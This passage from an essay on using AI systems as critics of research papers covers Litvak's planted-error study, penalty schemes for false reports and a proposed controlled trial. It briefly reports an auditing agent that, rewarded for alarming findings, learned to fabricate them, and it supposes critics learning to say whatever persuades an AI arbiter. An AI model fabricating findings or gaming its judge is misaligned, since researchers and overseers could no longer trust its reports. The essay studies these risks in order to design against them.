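A critic that runs on the same model as the author may accept the same mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one AI system to look for flaws in another's economic proofs, and warns that a flawed step would pass if both systems judged it correct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how much using different critics helps. The best system found 71, and running the same model three times found no more. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the total to 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised it to 93.

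Models from different companies still share many weaknesses. If each had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Such an omission could conceal p-hacking, but a critic with the run log could find the missing information there, even if it didn't notice that the statement was gone.

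Paying critics to find errors also rewards them for seeing errors everywhere. Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* reports a similar worry about people who hunt errors for profit. An agent could file thousands of bad reports, far more than a person would have time to file. Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditing agent for alarming findings, and it learned to fabricate them.

The obvious remedy is to charge for false reports. Suppose a critic earns r points for each error that an arbiter upholds and loses c points for each one the arbiter rejects. Reporting a suspected error then pays only if the critic's chance of being right is above

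c / (r + c)

If false reports carry no penalty, the critic should report everything. If it earns 1 point for a correct report and loses 4 for a false one, it should report an error only when it is at least 80% sure. A critic with a reasonable suspicion of something serious would then say nothing, so the reward should rise with severity, as it does in ERROR. If a correct report of a serious error earns 4 points and the penalty stays the same, the critic can report one when it is only 50% sure.

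All of these methods depend on an arbiter to settle disputes. Rerunning the code can settle a dispute about a calculation, but not one about whether a questionnaire measures depression. A human arbiter who had to settle thousands of such disputes would become a bottleneck. An AI arbiter could handle them, but critics trained on its decisions would learn to say whatever persuades it, so people would still have to re-judge a random sample of those decisions.

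Neither ERROR nor the red team had a control group, so nobody knows how much either improves research. A controlled trial would be fairly easy with agents. Researchers could have agents write 240 papers about datasets whose true answers the researchers know, send a random half to a critic, and let the agents revise. If critics cut the share of papers with a false conclusion from 30% to 15%, a trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the papers should be sound before review, so that the researchers can also count how many correct conclusions agents abandon because of a critic.
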